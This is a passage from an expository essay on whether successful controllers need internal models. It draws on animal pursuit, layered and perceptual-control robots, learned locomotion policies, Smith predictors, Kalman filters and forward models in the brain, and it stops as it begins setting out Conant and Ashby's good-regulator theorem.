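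The head movements are better evidence for this than the body turns. The dragonfly turns even while the prey flies steadily, so it isn't controlling only the prey's direction, but a feedback loop that controlled body alignment would also turn the body until the error was gone. Lin and Leonardo (2017), in *Heuristic Rules Underlying Dragonfly Prey Selection And Interception*, describe the steering as keeping three variables constant: the prey stays directly overhead, the body points along the prey's path and the head points at the prey. The head movements might not be predictive either. The earlier report left open whether they were *proprioceptive*, meaning that sensors in the body detect its turning and trigger the correction without visual feedback.

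Brain recordings provide more direct evidence that dragonflies predict how prey will move. Wiederman, Fabian and colleagues (2017), in *A predictive focus of gain modulation encodes target trajectories in insect vision*, found neurons that become more sensitive just ahead of a moving target and less sensitive elsewhere around it. If the target disappears for a while, the sensitive region spreads forward along its path. The dragonfly's brain therefore holds information about where the prey should appear next, but that information alone doesn't predict the results of the dragonfly's own actions.

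Other hunting insects may need only a simpler mechanism. Fabian, Sumner and colleagues (2018), in *Interception by two predatory fly species*, reconstructed the flights of robber flies and killer flies and explained them with *proportional navigation*, a feedback rule in which the hunter turns at a rate proportional to how fast the direction to its prey is changing. Martin, Sparks and colleagues (2024), in *Fish couple forecasting with feedback control to chase and capture moving prey*, point out a weakness in most studies of this kind. When targets move smoothly, slightly old information is nearly as good as a forecast, so it is hard to tell from a pursuit path which one the hunter used.

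They therefore projected virtual prey above rainbow trout and made it change direction abruptly at close range. The trout reacted after about 42 milliseconds and came within 1.5 centimetres of the target in about 92% of 112 trials. No setting of proportional navigation could match this. At low gain the simulated fish turned too little after the prey's manoeuvre, and at high gain it overshot. Another model extended the prey's path in a straight line, separately predicted the fish's own movement, and steered by the expected angle between them. It missed by about as much as real trout did. In further simulations, this model caught the most prey when it forecast about 42 milliseconds ahead, just enough to make up for the reaction delay.

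## Robots that walk and balance

The builder of a robot can list everything it stores, whereas a biologist has to infer from a trout's turns whether it predicts its prey's path. Many early mobile robots used their sensors to build a model of their surroundings, planned a route with it and followed that route. In *Intelligence without representation* (1991), Rodney Brooks argued that such models get in the way of simple kinds of intelligence. A robot that can sense its surroundings at any moment has little need for a stored model that may already be out of date. Brooks therefore built the controller from layers, one for each activity, instead of separate parts for perception, modelling and planning. Each layer connected sensors to motors and produced a complete behaviour.

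### Brooks's layered robots

One of these robots, Allen, had a ring of sonar sensors and three layers. The lowest layer avoided obstacles. It treated each sonar echo as a force pushing the robot away, stronger for nearer objects, and turned the robot in the direction of the total force. The middle layer chose a new random heading about every ten seconds, combined it with the force from the obstacles, and sent the result to the motors in place of the lowest layer's command. The top layer picked a distant place to explore, replaced the random heading with one towards that place, and corrected for any detours around obstacles. Brooks added each layer only once the ones beneath it worked, and the lower layers kept running.

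Allen's sonar readings carried information about the room, but new readings replaced them about once a second. The closest thing to a lasting model was in the top layer, which had to track the robot's own movement to correct for a detour. Brooks accepted that numbers passed between the parts of his robots but denied that they worked as symbols for things like chairs and walls. He thought that only an observer would credit such a robot with a central representation, which would make that representation an attributed model.

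Layered robots did well when the right action depended on what the sensors could detect at that moment. Hannibal, a six-legged robot in the same style, ran about 1,500 small processes side by side, walked over rough ground and tolerated many hardware failures. Herbert, which looked for drink cans in offices, closed its hand whenever something interrupted a beam between its fingers, so it would also take a can that a person held out. Longer tasks were harder, and there is no record of Herbert completing a whole can-collecting run without a fault. Engineers also complained that upper layers interfered with the inner workings of lower ones, so a small change at the bottom could force them to redesign everything. Sensors could not replace a model for places out of their range, so when Brooks's group wanted a robot that could return to places it had visited, Maja Matarić built one, called Toto,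 that stored a map of landmarks.

### A six-legged walker

*Control of a multi-legged robot based on hierarchical PCT* (Kennaway, 1999) describes a simulated six-legged robot called Archy. Archy also has layers, but they are connected more strictly than in Brooks's design, where any layer could take over the motors. As perceptual control theory proposes, only Archy's lowest loops drive the joints, and higher loops act by setting references for lower ones.

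Each of Archy's 18 joints has its own loop, which senses how fast the joint is turning, compares this with a reference speed and applies a torque. Six higher-level loops control the body's height, forward and sideways position relative to the feet, heading, pitch and roll. A fixed table of 108 entries, each 1, 0 or −1, connects the outputs of these six loops to the 18 joints. If the body is too low, for example, the height loop makes all six shoulders swing down and all six elbows open. Most joints receive signals from several body loops, and each body loop opposes the side effects of the others as it would any other disturbance.

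The simulation includes wind and shoves. When the user switches on a downward force, the legs push up harder and the body appears to stay still, although no variable in the controller represents the force. If the user turns off the height loop, the body drops to the ground, and turning the loop back on raises the body again. The robot also holds its posture after losing some of its legs, provided it can still balance on the rest.

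By default, neither level adds up its error over time, so a steady push leaves a small lasting displacement, as the open window did in the heated room. Suppose the body loop sets a target joint speed of a·e when the body is a distance e out of place, and the joint loop applies a torque of b for each unit of error in speed. A joint at rest then applies a torque of a·b·e, so the displacement is the torque needed to resist the push divided by a·b. Because the gains a and b multiply, the displacement can be too small to see.

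To walk, the robot lifts its legs in pairs, swings them forwards and puts them down in a fixed order. This moves the centre of its footprint forwards and leaves the body too far back, so the body loops swing all six legs backwards to correct the error. With two more controllers that steered it towards a landmark, Archy climbed up and down a short staircase, although nothing in its controller represented the stairs. An earlier version had failed on the stairs because it kept its body level relative to gravity, and a robot of that shape can climb only if it tilts with the stairs. Kennaway fixed this by having the robot control its body's tilt relative to its feet instead. He used his knowledge of staircases to choose that perception, but the robot stores none of it.

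Kennaway wrote that Archy had no model of its surroundings or itself. He later qualified the claim that it had no model of itself, since calculating the positions of the feet from the joint angles requires the lengths of the limbs. The table of connections could also count as a model, because it records which way each joint moves the body, but the controller never uses it to predict anything.

The demonstration was also easier than real walking. The simulated legs had no mass, and each lift or swing happened instantly, so the robot never had to balance while a heavy leg was moving.

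### The same idea on real rocks

Barter and Yin (2021), in *Achieving natural behavior in a robot using neurally inspired hierarchical perceptual control*, built a physical robot with four legs, 12 joints and four levels of control loops. From the bottom up, the levels control the torque at each joint, the speed of each joint, the position and tilt of the body and feet, and the distance and direction to a target. Each leg has a rhythm generator that switches it between the body loops and the foot loops. The body loops use the leg while it is on the ground, and the foot loops lift and place it.

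The experimenters set the robot 100 targets over 37 sessions on piled or loose rocks. They report that it reached them reliably at about 8 centimetres per second, and they attribute the low speed to cheap motors, which lifted the feet less than 2 centimetres. When they switched off the pitch loop while the robot was stepping on the spot, its body gradually tipped, and it levelled out when they switched the loop back on.

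Barter and Yin say that their design needs no model of the environment and no explicit *forward kinematics*, the calculation of limb positions from joint angles. The first claim is right in that the robot has no model of the rocks. The second seems inconsistent with their own description, in which the robot uses trigonometry and the known lengths of its limbs to turn joint angles into positions. The controller also adjusts its outputs to the robot's posture, because raising a crouching body by a centimetre takes different joint movements from raising one on tiptoe. It therefore contains a good deal of information about the geometry of the robot's body.

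The robot also stores an estimate of its position. It has no camera, so it calculates the estimate by adding up its body's movements relative to the feet on the ground, and steers by the difference between this estimate and the target's coordinates. Like the pair of joined thermometers, this is a small structural model. It can also be wrong, because if a foot slips on a loose rock, the estimate will include movement that never happened and the robot will head for the wrong spot.

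### Balancing on two wheels

A six-legged robot can stand still, but a pendulum balanced upright on a cart falls unless the cart keeps moving beneath it. Powers (1999), in *An experiment with a simple method for controlling an inverted pendulum*, balanced a simulated one with five nested loops. Johnson, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Implementation of a Perceptual Controller for an Inverted Pendulum Robot*, note that this version could come to rest in the wrong place, and used a revision with four:

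1. The outermost loop compares the position of the pendulum's weight, or bob, with the reference and sets a reference for the bob's speed.
2. The next loop compares that reference with the bob's actual speed and sets a reference for the horizontal distance between cart and bob. It uses a leaky integrator, a running total of the error that gradually fades.
3. The third loop compares that reference with the actual distance and sets a reference for the cart's speed.
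4. The innermost loop compares that reference with the cart's actual speed and sets the force on the cart.

To move the pendulum to the right, the cart first has to roll left so that the pendulum leans right. No loop plans this detour. It happens because the outer loops set a rightward lean as the target, and the cart can produce that lean only by rolling left. The designer's knowledge of pendulums is in the choice and order of the four variables.

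Johnson and colleagues compared these loops with a standard method, the *linear quadratic regulator* (LQR). To design one, an engineer writes linear equations for the machine and puts a cost on each kind of error, and software calculates the gains that minimise the total cost. In their simulation, with all the references at zero, the cost was

J = ∫ (x² + ẋ² + 10θ² + 100θ̇² + 0.01F²) dt

Here x is the cart's position, θ is the pendulum's angle, F is the force, and a dot means a rate of change. The finished controller consists of four gains, one for each of x, ẋ, θ and θ̇. Tests on a real two-wheeled Lego robot also included a third controller of the same form, with gains chosen by hand.

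| Test | Nested loops | LQR | Hand-chosen gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated push of 5 newtons for 1.5 seconds | Cart hardly moved | Nearly 6 seconds to settle | Not tested |
| Lego robot's tilt while holding its place | About 2° | Swings of about 5° | Swings of about 5° |
| Lego robot's position | Within 5 mm | Drifted | Drifted |

With the nested loops, the Lego robot also moved to new positions 20 and 40 centimetres away. It recovered from shoves that displaced it by more than 15 centimetres, although one recovery took over 25 seconds.

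It is unclear how much of this advantage comes from the nested design. Johnson and colleagues tuned all the controllers by hand and say this rules out a definitive ranking. Their cost function for the LQR also put little weight on position. If the quantities are in standard units, being 10 centimetres out of place is penalised no more than the pendulum turning at 0.6 degrees per second, so the simulated LQR's slow return may largely reflect those weights. The nested loops included an integrator and the LQR did not, though engineers can add one to an LQR to reduce drift. Another group's LQR had held a similar Lego robot to within about 3°. Johnson and colleagues ran the shove test only on the nested loops because they could not repeat a shove exactly, yet they also report that the other two controllers could not recover from shoves of similar size.

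The experiment also doesn't compare a controller that has a model with one that doesn't, because the LQR controller only multiplies four measurements by four fixed numbers while it runs. The engineer uses the pendulum's equations to calculate those numbers, but the controller doesn't contain the equations.

### Policies trained in a simulator

Reinforcement learning can replace the engineer's calculation with practice. A policy tries out actions, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's weights to make actions that lead to more reward more likely. A real robot might break before it had practised enough, so engineers usually train the policy in a simulator. The simulator uses masses, friction and contact forces to calculate where each part of the robot will be a few milliseconds later. Although the simulator is a detailed predictive model, the training still counts as model-free because the policy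 only acts in the simulator and never uses it to look ahead.

In *RMA*, Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021) trained a policy called Rapid Motor Adaptation for the A1, a 12-kilogram four-legged robot. Training took 1.2 billion simulated decisions, which a desktop computer completed in a day. A real robot making 100 decisions a second would have needed about four and a half months. The reward favoured walking forwards at up to 0.35 metres per second and penalised jerky or wasteful movement. If a movement tended to make the simulated robot fall, training changed the policy's weights in a way that made that movement less likely in that situation. The physics therefore shaped the weights by affecting which actions were rewarded, but training did not require the weights to contain a way of calculating the physics.

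The policy chooses a target angle for each of the 12 joints, and fixed feedback loops turn these angles into motor torques. The policy therefore sets references for the loops below it, much as Archy's body loops do.

The simulator also varied friction, payload, motor strength and terrain. At first, a small network compressed the true values, given as 17 numbers, into a code of eight numbers for the policy to use. This network and the policy were trained together to increase reward. A real robot can't look up the true values, so the researchers trained a second network to estimate the code from the last half-second of commands and movements. These contain the necessary information because the same command moves a leg differently on a slippery floor or under a heavy load. The researchers trained the second network while the robot walked using that network's early, inaccurate estimates, so that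 the network would also learn from the resulting stumbles.

Kumar and colleagues tested several versions in a simulator that kept changing the conditions:

| What the policy received about the conditions | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| The true eight-number code | 76.2% |
| An estimate of the eight-number code | 73.5% |
| Nothing (trained to cope with all conditions) | 62.4% |
| An estimate of all 17 physical values | 56.5% |
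| An eight-number code that was never updated | 52.1% |

Estimating the conditions clearly helped, but a policy with no estimate still succeeded in most runs. A policy that estimated the physical values themselves did worse than one with no estimate. Kumar and colleagues explain that different combinations of values can affect movement in the same way, which makes them hard to tell apart, and that an estimate only needs to lead to the right action. The cruise control's integrator likewise combined the effects of a hill and a headwind into one number.

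In another test, the researchers covered the real robot's feet in plastic and had it cross an oily plastic sheet, which it did in 90% of runs. In one run that they analysed, two numbers in the code changed when the robot slipped and stayed changed while the floor was slippery, even after the robot had roughly recovered its normal rhythm. The cruise control's stored number also stayed changed on the hill. The code describes present conditions, not the results of possible actions, so it is not a predictive model as Richens and colleagues define one.

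The robot also walked on sand and mud without failing and got down the steps on a hiking trail in 70% of trials, although its training included neither sinking ground nor stairs. Barter and Yin wrote in the same year that learned policies perform poorly when the environment changes. These results are evidence against such a general claim.

### What newer policies infer

More recent systems estimate a wider range of quantities from the robot's own movement. *FR-Net* (2025), which helps fallen four-legged robots get up, infers how the robot's mass is distributed and which parts of its body are touching something. *Proprioceptive Force Estimation for Quadruped Locomotion and Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) trains a network to estimate the total outside force on the robot in three directions, which Archy's controller had no variable for.

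*Locomotion with Online Awareness of Dynamics for Precision Footholds* (2026) describes a simulated robot that identifies its payload while walking along narrow beams. It succeeded in 96.5% of trials, compared with 97.8% for a version that was given the true payload values. A learned summary of the robot's dynamics improved performance even when the policy also had the true values, so the summary evidently contains something useful for walking beyond mass and balance.

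In these systems, the designers chose what the networks should estimate and trained them to estimate it. The results show that recent movement contains this information and that it can help a policy, but they don't show that a policy trained on reward alone would learn to extract it.

Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SleepWalking*, examined the internal workings of a policy for a simulated humanoid with no camera or other terrain sensor. The policy updates a memory at every step. During training, a second network had to reconstruct the robot's velocity, its next sensor readings and the height of the surrounding ground from this memory. The researchers then removed the second network, so the finished policy turns memory into action without calculating these quantities explicitly.

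To find out what information remained, they used linear probes, which estimate a quantity as a weighted sum of a network's internal activity. A score of 1 means perfect recovery, and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. In the last layer before the action, the probes scored 0.76 for the robot's velocity, 0.66 for the slope ahead and 0.54 for the ground heights. They scored much higher for the second network's *reconstructions* of the slope (0.93) and the heights (0.92). The activity just before the action therefore follows the robot's estimate of the ground more closely than the ground itself.

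The slope estimate could be badly wrong at first. When the robot's foot hit the first stair, the reconstructed slope was 0.175 radians, although the true slope was about 0.3. After 0.42 seconds and several more contacts, the estimate had risen above 0.5. It moved back towards the true value about a second after the first contact.

Pan and colleagues also fed the reconstructed sensor readings back into the policy in place of real ones for one second, or 50 decisions. The imagined robot kept climbing when the test began during steady climbing, but ended up badly off balance when it began just after the first contact with a stair. The memory and the second network together therefore form a predictive model that is accurate during familiar, rhythmic movement but fails after a surprise. However, this model predicts only the results of actions the policy is going to take, and the finished robot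 doesn't run it.

The extra training in reconstruction makes it hard to know what reward alone would have produced. The layers near the output weren't directly trained to reconstruct anything, but they receive their input from a memory that was. On a scale of terrain difficulty, a blind policy with no memory reached 4.2, the policy with memory and reconstruction reached 5.5, and one that received a map of the ground reached 5.9. Memory and reconstruction together closed most of the gap, but this comparison doesn't separate their effects, and the policy with no memory was also a much smaller network.

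### Planners that carry a model

The controller supplied with the A1 uses model predictive control, which repeatedly plans the robot's next movements with a model of its dynamics. Kumar and colleagues compared it with their learned policy on the real robot, usually with five trials of each task. The supplied controller failed on uneven foam, which the learned policy always crossed, and began to struggle with a payload of 8 kilograms. The learned policy carried up to 12 kilograms with a high success rate, although it had been trained with payloads of only up to 6 kilograms. This is weak evidence about planners in general, because there were few trials and the only planner tested was the one supplied with a fairly cheap robot.

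Other results support the same conclusion. *Adapting Rapid Motor Adaptation for Bipedal Robots* (2022) reports that a version of Rapid Motor Adaptation outperformed a model-based controller on Cassie, a two-legged robot. *Attention-Based Map Encoding for Learning Generalized Legged Locomotion* (2025) describes learned policies that let robots cross terrain with few footholds and steady themselves in ways that are hard to achieve with model-based methods, which typically rely on handwritten rules about when each foot touches the ground.

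Planners have improved too. *Whole-Body Model-Predictive Control of Legged Robots with MuJoCo* (2025) used a standard physics simulator to plan in real time on real robots. This method controlled a full-sized humanoid and made a four-legged robot walk on two legs. A physics simulator can therefore be used only to train a robot, or it can be the model that the robot uses at every step.

Engineers can also use a planner during training instead of while the robot operates. In *Reinforcement Learning for Legged Robots*, Miller, Fahmi and colleagues (2023) trained a policy to imitate movements and torques from a model-based planner. The policy was less sensitive to errors in the model than model-based controllers, and in some cases it outperformed them.

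A policy may need little experience of physics. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Quadruped Walking from Seconds of Demonstration*, trained real four-legged robots to walk from a few seconds of recorded movement, with no further practice during training. They attribute this partly to walking being a repeated cycle, so the policy only has to be right near that cycle. However, the policy learned by imitating something that could already walk.

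| System | Knowledge used in design or training | Model or estimate used while running |
|---|---|---|
| Archy | Kennaway's understanding of legs and stairs | Limb lengths |
| Robot by Barter and Yin | The designers' understanding of legs | Limb lengths and estimated position |
| LQR for the pendulum | Equations of the pendulum | None |
| Rapid Motor Adaptation | Physics simulator | Eight-number estimate of conditions |
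| Planner using MuJoCo | Physics simulator | The physics simulator |

The difference between the last two rows matters most when the goal changes. An engineer can give the planner a new goal by changing the objective it minimises, and the planner can use the same simulator to work out what to do. The policy from Kumar and colleagues has no input for a goal and would need more training to walk backwards. The simulator it trained in could have predicted the results of stepping backwards, but the reward favoured retaining only what helped the policy walk forwards.

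## Processes that respond late: the case for prediction

A walking robot can sense the floor almost as soon as it puts down a foot, but many processes respond much later. Someone who turns the tap of an old shower may wait half a minute for the temperature to change. If they keep turning it while they wait, the water alternates between freezing and scalding. Delay is the strongest argument for building a model into a controller, because a controller that acts on old readings can make the error worse.

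### How delay limits a simple loop

Take the proportional loop that heated the room, and let its readings arrive T seconds late. Let K be the controller's gain multiplied by the strength of its effect on the controlled variable. Call the error x, because the letter e is needed for the number 2.718. With a constant reference,

dx/dt = −K·x(t − T) − d

The loop now responds to the error of T seconds ago. Without a disturbance, x = exp(zt) is a solution if

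z = −K·exp(−zT)

At the edge of instability, the error oscillates at a constant size, so z = iω. The equation then splits into K·cos(ωT) = 0 and ω = K·sin(ωT). The smallest gain that satisfies both has ωT = π/2 and ω = K, so the loop is stable only if K·T is below π/2. At that limit a full cycle takes 4T seconds. The strongest correction therefore arrives a quarter of a cycle late, when the error has already returned to zero, and pushes it past zero in the opposite direction.

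For the error to die away without oscillating, z must be a negative real number, −s. Then K = s·exp(−sT), and the right side has a maximum of 1/(eT), at s = 1/T. Avoiding oscillation therefore requires K·T to be at most 1/e, or about 0.37. Haskovec (2020), in *Exponential decay for negative feedback loop with distributed delay*, gives the same two limits on K·T, 1/e and π/2. Between them the error oscillates but dies out, and above π/2 the oscillations grow without bound.

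Suppose a person steadies a cursor with a delay of 0.2 seconds while a disturbance pushes it along at 10 millimetres per second. The settled error is d/K, as before:

| Gain K (per second) | K·T | Behaviour after a shove | Error under the steady push |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.84 | 0.37 | Returns without swinging | 5.4 mm |
| 5 | 1 | Swings about once a second, dying out | 2 mm |
| 7.85 | 1.57 | Swings forever, every 0.8 seconds | 1.3 mm on average |

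Without the delay, a higher gain could make the error as small as you like. An integrator would remove the lasting error here too, but it also responds late, so it lowers the gain at which the loop becomes unstable.

### The Smith predictor

In 1957 the engineer Otto Smith proposed a controller that simulates the process without its delay. MathWorks' *Control of Processes with Long Dead Time*, a worked example from a software company, applies it to a process with numbers typical of the chemical industry. If the process were water flowing through a heater and then down a long pipe to a thermometer, one extra unit of heating would eventually warm the water by 5.6 degrees. The thermometer would show no change for 93.9 seconds, then register 63% of the rise over the next 40.2 seconds.

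An ordinary proportional and integral (PI) controller takes about 600 seconds to settle after a change of setting. Raising its gain soon makes it unstable. The Smith predictor wraps a simulation around the same kind of controller:

1. It feeds each heating command to a simulated heater with no pipe, which gives the temperature the water should have as it leaves the heater.
2. It delays that simulated temperature by 93.9 seconds, which gives the reading the thermometer should show now.
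3. It subtracts this expected reading from the real one. The gap contains whatever the simulation left out, such as colder water coming in.
4. It smooths the gap, adds it to the undelayed temperature from the first step, and gives the sum to the PI controller as its perception.

If the simulation is accurate and nothing disturbs the water, the gap is zero and the PI controller works as if the pipe did not exist. This let MathWorks raise the controller's gain from 0.05 to 0.57. The simulated error then shrinks with a time constant of 12.5 seconds, so the real water comes within 2% of a new setting after about 140 seconds, including an unavoidable delay of 94 seconds.

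The predictor helps much less with unexpected disturbances. If the incoming water turns cold, the thermometer doesn't register the change for 94 seconds, and the first corrected water takes another 94 seconds to arrive. *Predictive Control*, a textbook chapter, compares a simple version of the predictor with a PI controller tuned to be equally tolerant of modelling errors. After a sudden, sustained disturbance, the accumulated error was 2.4 units for the predictor and 2 for the PI controller. The chapter concludes that the predictor's main advantage is in following changes to the setting.

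It also depends on knowing the delay. In another of the chapter's examples, the process has a time constant of 1 second. A predictor designed for a 2-second delay becomes unstable if the real delay is 27% longer, and one designed for an 8-second delay becomes unstable if it is just 7% longer. When MathWorks tried its design on processes with delays of 90 and 100 seconds, it had to smooth the gap more heavily to get consistent results, which slowed the response slightly. The basic predictor also cannot control an unstable process, such as an upright pendulum, because any small difference between the simulation and the real process keeps growing.

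The Smith predictor has a structural model, since its two simulated temperatures are related in the same way as the water temperature at the heater and the thermometer reading. It also has a predictive model, because it calculates the effect of each heating command. Its model is a copy of the process under control, whereas the internal model principle requires a copy of whatever generates the disturbance.

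### Hiding the simulation

*Predictive Control* also shows that the separate simulation can disappear from the diagram. If the designer asks the loop to respond as fast as the heater does by itself, the whole predictor reduces to

u = (r − y)/5.6 + w

40.2·dw/dt = u(t − 93.9) − w

Here u is the heating command, r the reference and y the thermometer reading. The stored number w is a smoothed copy of the controller's own output from 94 seconds earlier. Although no part is labelled as a temperature, multiplying w by 5.6 gives exactly the thermometer reading that the simulation predicted, so the controller still contains the model in different units.

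This way of reading a controller is too permissive, however. Without the delay in the second equation, the rule becomes an ordinary PI controller. By the same reasoning, every PI controller simulates some heater, whose strength and time constant can be calculated from the controller's two settings. The PI controller that took 600 seconds to settle would simulate a heater with no pipe and more than three times the strength of the real one. As with the bacterium's imaginary swimmer, what matters is whether the simulated process resembles the real one, and of these two controllers, only the Smith predictor meets that test.

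### Hidden state and the Kalman filter

The warm water in the pipe affects future readings, but no sensor measures it. Engineers call the quantities that determine what a system will do next its *state*, and some of them are usually hidden or measured badly. A *Kalman filter* estimates them. Grush (2002), in *An introduction to the main principles of emulation*, explains it with pool balls filmed by a blurry camera. The filter uses the laws of motion to predict where the balls will move, compares the picture they would produce with the camera's picture, and corrects its estimate part of the way towards what the camera shows. The correction is larger when the camera is more reliable relative to the prediction.

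A linear regulator, like the one that balanced the pendulum on wheels, then multiplies the estimates by fixed gains to get the action. Here is the combination for a single quantity v with a noisy reading y. Without disturbances the quantity follows dv/dt = a·v + b·u, and the aim is to hold it at zero:

dn/dt = a·n + b·u + h(y − n)

u = −g·n

The estimate is n. The terms a·n + b·u are the prediction, h sets how strongly the reading corrects it, and g is the regulator's gain. Because u is just −g times n, we can eliminate n:

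du/dt = −(b·g + h − a)·u − g·h·y

This rule turns readings into actions, and it has only two numbers in it. Suppose one engineer thinks that the quantity stays where it is put (a = 0, b = 1) and chooses g = 2 and h = 3. Another thinks that it drifts back to zero by itself and that the actuator is half as strong (a = −1.5, b = 0.5), and chooses g = 3 and h = 2. Both end up with

du/dt = −5u − 6y

Each design is optimal for some choice of cost function and noise levels. Someone who found the finished controller could not tell which process it was designed for. Bernhardsson and Åström do the same algebra for processes with many variables in *Control System Design*. The merged controller still stores as many numbers as the process has state variables.

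Whether the merged controller "contains a model" depends on what "model" means. It still contains an estimate of the present state, because u is proportional to that estimate, but it no longer has a separate predictive model. In the original version, an engineer could feed the prediction a different action and see what would follow, but in the merged version the action and the estimate are one number. If the actuator weakened, the engineer could correct b in the original version and recalculate the gains, but the merged rule has no b to correct.

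So a controller's behaviour cannot show whether it has a separate model, because that is a claim about its parts. Andrew (1967), in *To model or not to model*, similarly showed that controllers that improve with practice may be mathematically equivalent with and without an explicit model. In *Closed Loop* (Blom, Powers and colleagues, 1993), a debate about how far engineers' ideas of control apply to people, the control engineer Hans Blom remarks that models are never unique, because one can always translate a model into an equivalent one.

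### Planning within limits

Model predictive control, the method behind some of the robot planners, keeps the model separate. Like the simulated fielder that replanned at every step, the controller finds the sequence of future actions with the best predicted score, carries out only the first part and then plans again. *Predictive Control* shows that when the controller looks only one step ahead, the process is linear and nothing limits the heater, this method reduces to a PI controller, a rule an engineer could have written down in advance.

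Planning is more useful when the controller's actions are limited. For example, a room might have a heater but no cooling, and a crowd might make it 6 degrees too warm for an hour. A thermostat would hold the room at its target temperature until the guests arrived, and could then only switch the heater off. A planner with a forecast could let the room cool by 3 degrees during the hour before. If all the cooling carried over, the room would be 3 degrees too cold for an hour and then 3 degrees too warm for an hour, so the sum of the squared errors would be 9 + 9 = 18 instead of 36. The planner needs a model of the room and a forecast of the crowd, and planning helps here only because the heater can't cool.

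Blom's example is the fastest trip to Mars in a rocket with unlimited fuel. The ship accelerates at full thrust to the midpoint, turns round and brakes at full thrust, so the only decision is when to turn. A fixed rule can make this decision without prediction. If the ship can measure its speed v and remaining distance, it should turn when the distance equals v²/(2f), where f is its deceleration under full thrust. The rule works for a trip of any length. A speed limit would require a new rule, whereas a planner would only need the limit added to its constraints.

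The drawback of this flexibility is that the planner can look only a limited way ahead, and *Predictive Control* describes guaranteeing stability under that limit as a key difficulty.

### Optimal control with no safety margin

A planner or filter is also only as good as its model. When a linear quadratic regulator can measure every state directly, the loop is guaranteed to stay stable even if the actuator is only about half as strong as the engineer assumed. In 1978 John Doyle asked whether any such guarantee remains when a Kalman filter has to estimate the states. He proved with a two-variable counterexample that none does:

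dx₁/dt = x₁ + x₂ + w

dx₂/dt = x₂ + m·u + w

The sensor gives a noisy reading of x₁ only, w is a random disturbance, and m is the true strength of the actuator. The filter's model assumes that m is 1. Doyle's algebra shows that the loop is unstable whenever m is larger than

1 + 1/(αβ), where α = 2 + √(4 + q) and β = 2 + √(4 + σ)

The designer chooses q, the weight given to errors relative to effort, and σ, the assumed strength of the disturbance relative to sensor noise. Since α and β are always more than 4, an actuator 6.25% stronger than expected is enough to make the loop unstable. With q and σ both at 60, α and β are 10, and the margin falls to 1%. Larger values of q and σ can make the margin arbitrarily small. Engineers had often raised these two numbers in the hope of making their controllers less sensitive to error.

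This fragility can be avoided. An ordinary PID controller can stabilise the same process as long as the actuator has at least about a third of its assumed strength. Engineers can also recover most of the regulator's margin by designing the filter as if very large disturbances entered at the actuator. But a controller that is optimal for its model may be close to failure when the real process differs slightly from the model, so engineers have to test each design for this separately.

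### Forward models in the brain

Nerves are slow enough for the delay limit to matter to people. Li, Sarma and colleagues argue in *Internal feedback in the cortical perception–action loop enables fast and accurate behavior* (2023) that delays inside the sensory and motor pathways can make control unstable. A common proposal is that the brain has a forward model, like the one proposed for dragonflies. The model uses a copy of each motor command to predict the resulting sensory signal, so the brain can respond before the real signal arrives, much as the Smith predictor does.

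Grush describes an experiment by Wolpert, Ghahramani and Jordan, published in 1995. People moved a hand for various lengths of time and then judged where it was. An external force helped the movement, resisted it or was absent. They generally overestimated how far the hand had travelled. The overestimate grew with the length of the movement up to about one second, then shrank to a steady level. A Kalman filter with a forward model reproduced this pattern under all three conditions. Early in the movement the estimate rests almost entirely on prediction, so errors build up, and later the senses correct them.

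This is good evidence that people combine prediction with sensation when they judge where a hand is. It is weaker evidence about how they steer the hand, because participants reported its position rather than correcting a movement. The fit also requires the forward model to be wrong in a consistent direction, since an accurate model would produce no average overestimate.

Other evidence concerns steering more directly. According to Grush, people correct some movements before feedback from the body could have reached the brain. People who can neither see nor feel an arm can still move it most of the way to a target, although they miss at the end. This second finding shows only that the brain can send suitable commands in advance, which does not require predicting their effects.

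Many researchers place forward models in the cerebellum, at the back of the brain. Grush cites a study from 2000 in which Hubbard and colleagues tested people with cerebellar damage. Most people who lift a large and a small object of equal weight feel that the large one is lighter, supposedly because they expected it to be heavier. The patients did not have this illusion. Hubbard and colleagues concluded that the cerebellum may simulate the lift beforehand. Damage to some other process that compares expected with felt weight would also explain the result.

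Grush adds that a forward model could be a lookup table of past commands and their results, or it could have separate parts for variables such as elbow angle and arm inertia. Both would be predictive models, but only the second would be a structural model, and none of these experiments can distinguish between them.

### The reply from perceptual control theory

Powers thought that people exaggerated the problem of delay. When Blom mentioned a study of jumping in which feedback from the joints would come too late to prevent injury, Powers replied that human feedback is exactly fast enough to explain how people behave. The same study found that real jumps differ substantially from mathematically optimal ones. Powers saw no reason to expect otherwise, since he thought that people are not optimal controllers and that a theory should match what they do.

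The control model that Bourbon and Powers fitted to a person's tracking had a gain of 8.64 per second, and Powers later estimated a delay of about an eighth of a second in similar tasks. The product of the two is 1.08, well below the stability limit of π/2 (about 1.57). With a delay of 0.2 seconds, the product would be 1.73 and the loop would be unstable. So plain feedback is fast enough for tracking if the shorter delay is right, though the gain and the delay come from different experiments.

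Quick reaches are harder for a simple feedback loop. With a delay of an eighth of a second and the highest gain that avoids oscillation, the loop needs about 0.7 seconds to cover 95% of the distance to a target that suddenly appears. People often reach faster than that. A loop that also used velocity could do better, as Parker and colleagues found for regular targets, but using velocity would itself be a small prediction.

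Bourbon and Powers argued that creatures that computed their actions in advance could survive only in implausibly stable worlds. This is a fair objection to a controller that ignores feedback. It applies less strongly to the Smith predictor and the Kalman filter, which use feedback to correct their predictions, though a delay only 7% longer than expected can still make a Smith predictor unstable. Grush accepts that a forward model would have to keep relearning as limbs grow and muscles strengthen or weaken.

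Mansell (2023) criticises hybrid theories that combine prediction with feedback but treat feedback as secondary. He argues that feedback should come first because it corrects inaccurate predictions, and that perceptual control theory can handle neural delays. Feedback probably should come first for slow or easily disturbed movements. But when a movement ends before any feedback arrives, that feedback can improve only the next attempt.

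## The theorem that every good regulator is a model

Conant and Ashby's *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (1970) presents a theorem that supposedly shows that every successful controller needs a model. They wrote that engineers had treated modelling as optional when designing a regulator, and that their proof made it compulsory. They also concluded that the brain must learn by forming models of its surroundings. Researchers still cite the theorem this way. Thobani's *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle* mentions an advice paper for new robotics students that cites the theorem as showing that learning an optimal policy entails learning a model.

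### What Conant and Ashby proved

In the theorem, the state of a system, S, and the action of a regulator, R, together determine an outcome, Z = ψ(R, S). Each state has a fixed probability. A regulator is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, p(R|S).

Conant and Ashby count a regulator as successful if it makes the entropy of the outcome as small as possible:

H(Z) = −Σ p(z)·log₂ p(z)

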